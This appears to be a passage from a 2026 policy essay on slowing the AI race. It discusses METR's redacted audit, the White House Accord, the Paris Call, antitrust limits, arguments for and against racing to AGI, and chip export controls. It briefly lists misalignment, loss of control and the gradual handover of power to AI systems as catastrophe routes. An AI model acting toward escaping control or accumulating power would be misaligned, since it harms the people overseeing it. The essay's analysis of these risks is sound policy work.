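METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how competition can obstruct verification. METR's staff saw confidential evidence and could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions mean Anthropic's rivals have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence themselves. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so the public can at least tell that the report is incomplete.

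### Promises to governments and between them

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

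The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

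These commitments remain voluntary, and they set no dates for the auditors' work. A company could hire an auditor on time and release several models before the auditor had finished examining any of them. The published deadlines also don't limit how fast a company can develop and release models. The accord might still slow the race indirectly if auditors find problems that take time to fix and the companies agree to fix them before release.

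The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has more varied signatories but less detail. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be useful even among a small group, because a fault in one company's agents may exist in another's. The testing promise is weaker, because a company under pressure can decide that testing isn't appropriate.

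Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can invite the United States and China to talks, which companies can't do, but he can't make them agree.

Nuclear-armed states have reached a narrower kind of agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and most other nuclear powers have said something similar. Leaders give up little by making this promise, but it would be very hard to verify because no state will let a rival inspect the software in its nuclear command system. The statements also do not cover automated defences, where an accidental war is more likely to begin.

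| Measure | Who has promised something | What outsiders can check | Whether it limits speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's plan | Anthropic, on outside evaluators; OpenAI made a similar pledge | Safety practices and training, subject to redactions | Only if companies and governments carry out the later steps |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Whatever the auditors may see and publish | No |
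| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No |
| UN appeal | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Undecided |
| Nuclear statements | Most nuclear-armed states, in varying terms | Very little | They keep launch decisions with people |

### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to delay better products closely resembles what competition law exists to prevent. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Public support for a rival's essay is weak evidence of a secret deal, but the lawsuit shows why a company's lawyers might advise against discussing the pace of development with competitors at all.

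AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by leading companies to keep challengers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

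The companies may not need a broad exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and found a similar view. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. For example, companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intended to challenge it. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so their answers may not represent the profession.

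US courts normally judge agreements between competitors by their effect on competition, not on safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended on the grounds that low bids led to unsafe work. An agreement to share test methods is much more likely to survive in court than an agreement to wait six months before releasing a model, although the wait would do more to slow a race.

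A law requiring all companies to wait would avoid most of this difficulty, because they would be obeying a government instead of making a deal with each other. Another of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation, arguing that the companies' own incentives won't make AI safe. A law would also let elected officials decide how much progress to give up, although they might choose badly or listen too closely to the largest companies.

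### The case for getting there first

Some people think it is a mistake to seek restraint at all. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs their argument before criticizing it. Its premises are that companies can build AGI soon and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of everyone else. On these premises, a democracy that holds back could permanently lose its freedom if an authoritarian rival is racing or likely to race.

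Delay also has downsides. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Safety research may also need advanced models, both to study and to do some of the work. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because China would otherwise overtake them. To illustrate with invented figures, if the leading country could build a dangerously powerful system in 30 months and its rival in 36, the leader could slow down by up to six months. How a country gets its lead therefore matters a great deal.

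| | Leader could build it | Rival could build it | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As things stand | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Both speed up | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Leader slows its rival down | Month 30 | Month 42 | 12 months |

Speeding up doubles the leader's lead, but the leader still can't wait beyond month 36 without being overtaken. It gains six more months with nearly finished systems, which are valuable if safety researchers need such systems to study. If the rival speeds up in response, the leader has six months less in total than it started with. Only slowing the rival down gives the leader more total time.

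### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad choice even for a selfish country that accepts most of the case for racing. In their many-risks argument, they observe that misalignment is only one way AGI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They list four others: people could use obedient AGI to dominate the world, a rival could start a war to prevent that, repeated disruptions could add up until societies collapse, and people could gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do what they are told.

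Better alignment doesn't directly remove any of those four risks. If each of the five risks had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be about 23 per cent, and solving alignment completely would lower it only to about 19 per cent. The real risks may not be independent, and aligned AI could help people deal with the others. But a country that wins the race and controls its AGI could still face a preventive attack or a struggle over who gives the AGI its orders.

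The remaining risks depend partly on diplomacy, laws and institutions, which can't speed up as easily as AI research. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to find out what is happening and discuss it.

Another argument is that racing makes safety tests less useful. Suppose evaluators find that the next model will be too powerful for anyone to control. That finding is useful only if the developer can stop, and a developer committed to winning has given up much of its ability to do so.

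Winning may be worth less than supporters expect. A country might need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, and they can prevent that by stealing the leading model, copying its behaviour by querying it, or sabotaging the data centre. AI that improves itself could produce a very large lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that these points are uncertain, and a government may not want to rely on them for its security.

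They express the argument through a series of payoffs for one country, in which higher numbers are better.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters' view of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting more of the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They point out that racing no longer beats holding back in every case, because a country now gets 3 either way if its rival holds back. But racing is never worse in the last row, and it is still better if the rival races, so the table alone doesn't show that racing is a mistake. Their conclusion also requires that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings extra benefits. If those benefits raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country would do better by holding back whenever it thought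 its rival more likely than not to do the same.

They say that the numbers only rank the outcomes. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, and they think such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that governments were not yet racing to AGI, partly because governments had invested little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. Trump's enthusiasm for American dominance in AI makes that harder to say of the United States in 2026, but it doesn't show that every government will race whatever others do.

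They doubt that the threat of sabotage described in *Superintelligence Strategy* could do more than delay dangerous systems, since it wouldn't stop gradual improvements in chips and algorithms. They prefer international agreements with verification and serious penalties, possibly economic sanctions, but admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing them. The argument against racing is therefore more convincing about the harm a race could do than about how to get out of one.

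### Export controls

Export controls on advanced chips are the most direct way to slow a rival down. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to get around earlier controls. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres.

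If that estimate is right, the controls could give American companies more time to be careful, but nothing requires them to use it that way. A company whose closest competitor is another American company may keep going as fast as before. The controls would reduce risk through pacing only if a government combined them with a limit on its own companies.

The controls can also make the rivalry worse. A Chinese official could reasonably see them as an attempt to win permanent dominance, especially while American officials talk about winning. China would then have more reason to build its own chips and less reason to accept inspections. If it succeeded in building them, the United States would lose its lead and could no longer threaten to cut supplies. Controls might be more useful in negotiations if the United States offered to relax them in return for verifiable restraint, though China might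 keep the chips and break the agreement.

In June 2026 the US government used the same power against an American company, applying export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forcing Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress describes the controls as unprecedented. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The episode shows that a government can stop a leading developer quickly, but it is a poor example to follow for pacing because companies can plan around a published limit much more easily than around a sudden order.

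### What the measures can cost

Any limit on speed puts the most honest competitors at a disadvantage if others cheat. A company that gives evaluators full access will probably report more problems than one that gives them limited access, so it may look more dangerous. Countries face the same problem, because journalists, courts and whistleblowers may expose a violation in a democracy, while an authoritarian government has more ways to hide one.

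Safety rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A $20 million audit takes 0.1 per cent of a company's annual revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent if it earns $100 million. A government can reduce this problem by applying the most expensive rules only to the most capable models, whose developers are usually rich. But a small company might then find a cheap way to build a dangerous model that those rules don't cover.

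Sacks responded to the September endorsements by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said a refusal would show that they were seeking rules to protect themselves. His suspicion is reasonable, but a refusal wouldn't confirm it, because in a Stag Hunt a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first. A better test is whether the companies support rules that would hurt them, such as letting independent evaluators delay the companies' releases.

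### Signs that a measure is failing

A measure is much easier to judge if somebody records how competitors behaved before it began. For an AI company, a useful record would include how many weeks it spent testing each model, how often it shortened a test, and how much time passed between major models. Without this record, the company can claim to have slowed down whatever its actual pace.

If a company still shortens testing whenever a rival announces a new model, or still releases models on the original dates when auditors keep finding serious problems, the pressure is the same as before. On-time releases don't prove failure by themselves, because a good safety team may fix problems early. Auditors should therefore record what the company changed as a result of their work, as well as whether it postponed anything.

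A company can also obey a limit on releases while continuing to race in private, which is especially worrying when it uses unreleased models to build better ones. Evaluators should measure progress inside the company, and the public should know if evaluators lose access or have to withhold more of their evidence each time. When a limit applies only to some companies or countries, regulators should watch whether researchers, computers and customers move to those it doesn't cover.

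A measure that makes one activity safer can lead competitors to take on a riskier one, as in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model. For example, an audit might reassure a company's board so much that it approves a far more powerful system. Governments should look at the total risk companies are taking, and be ready to drop a measure that mainly makes companies feel safe enough to go faster.
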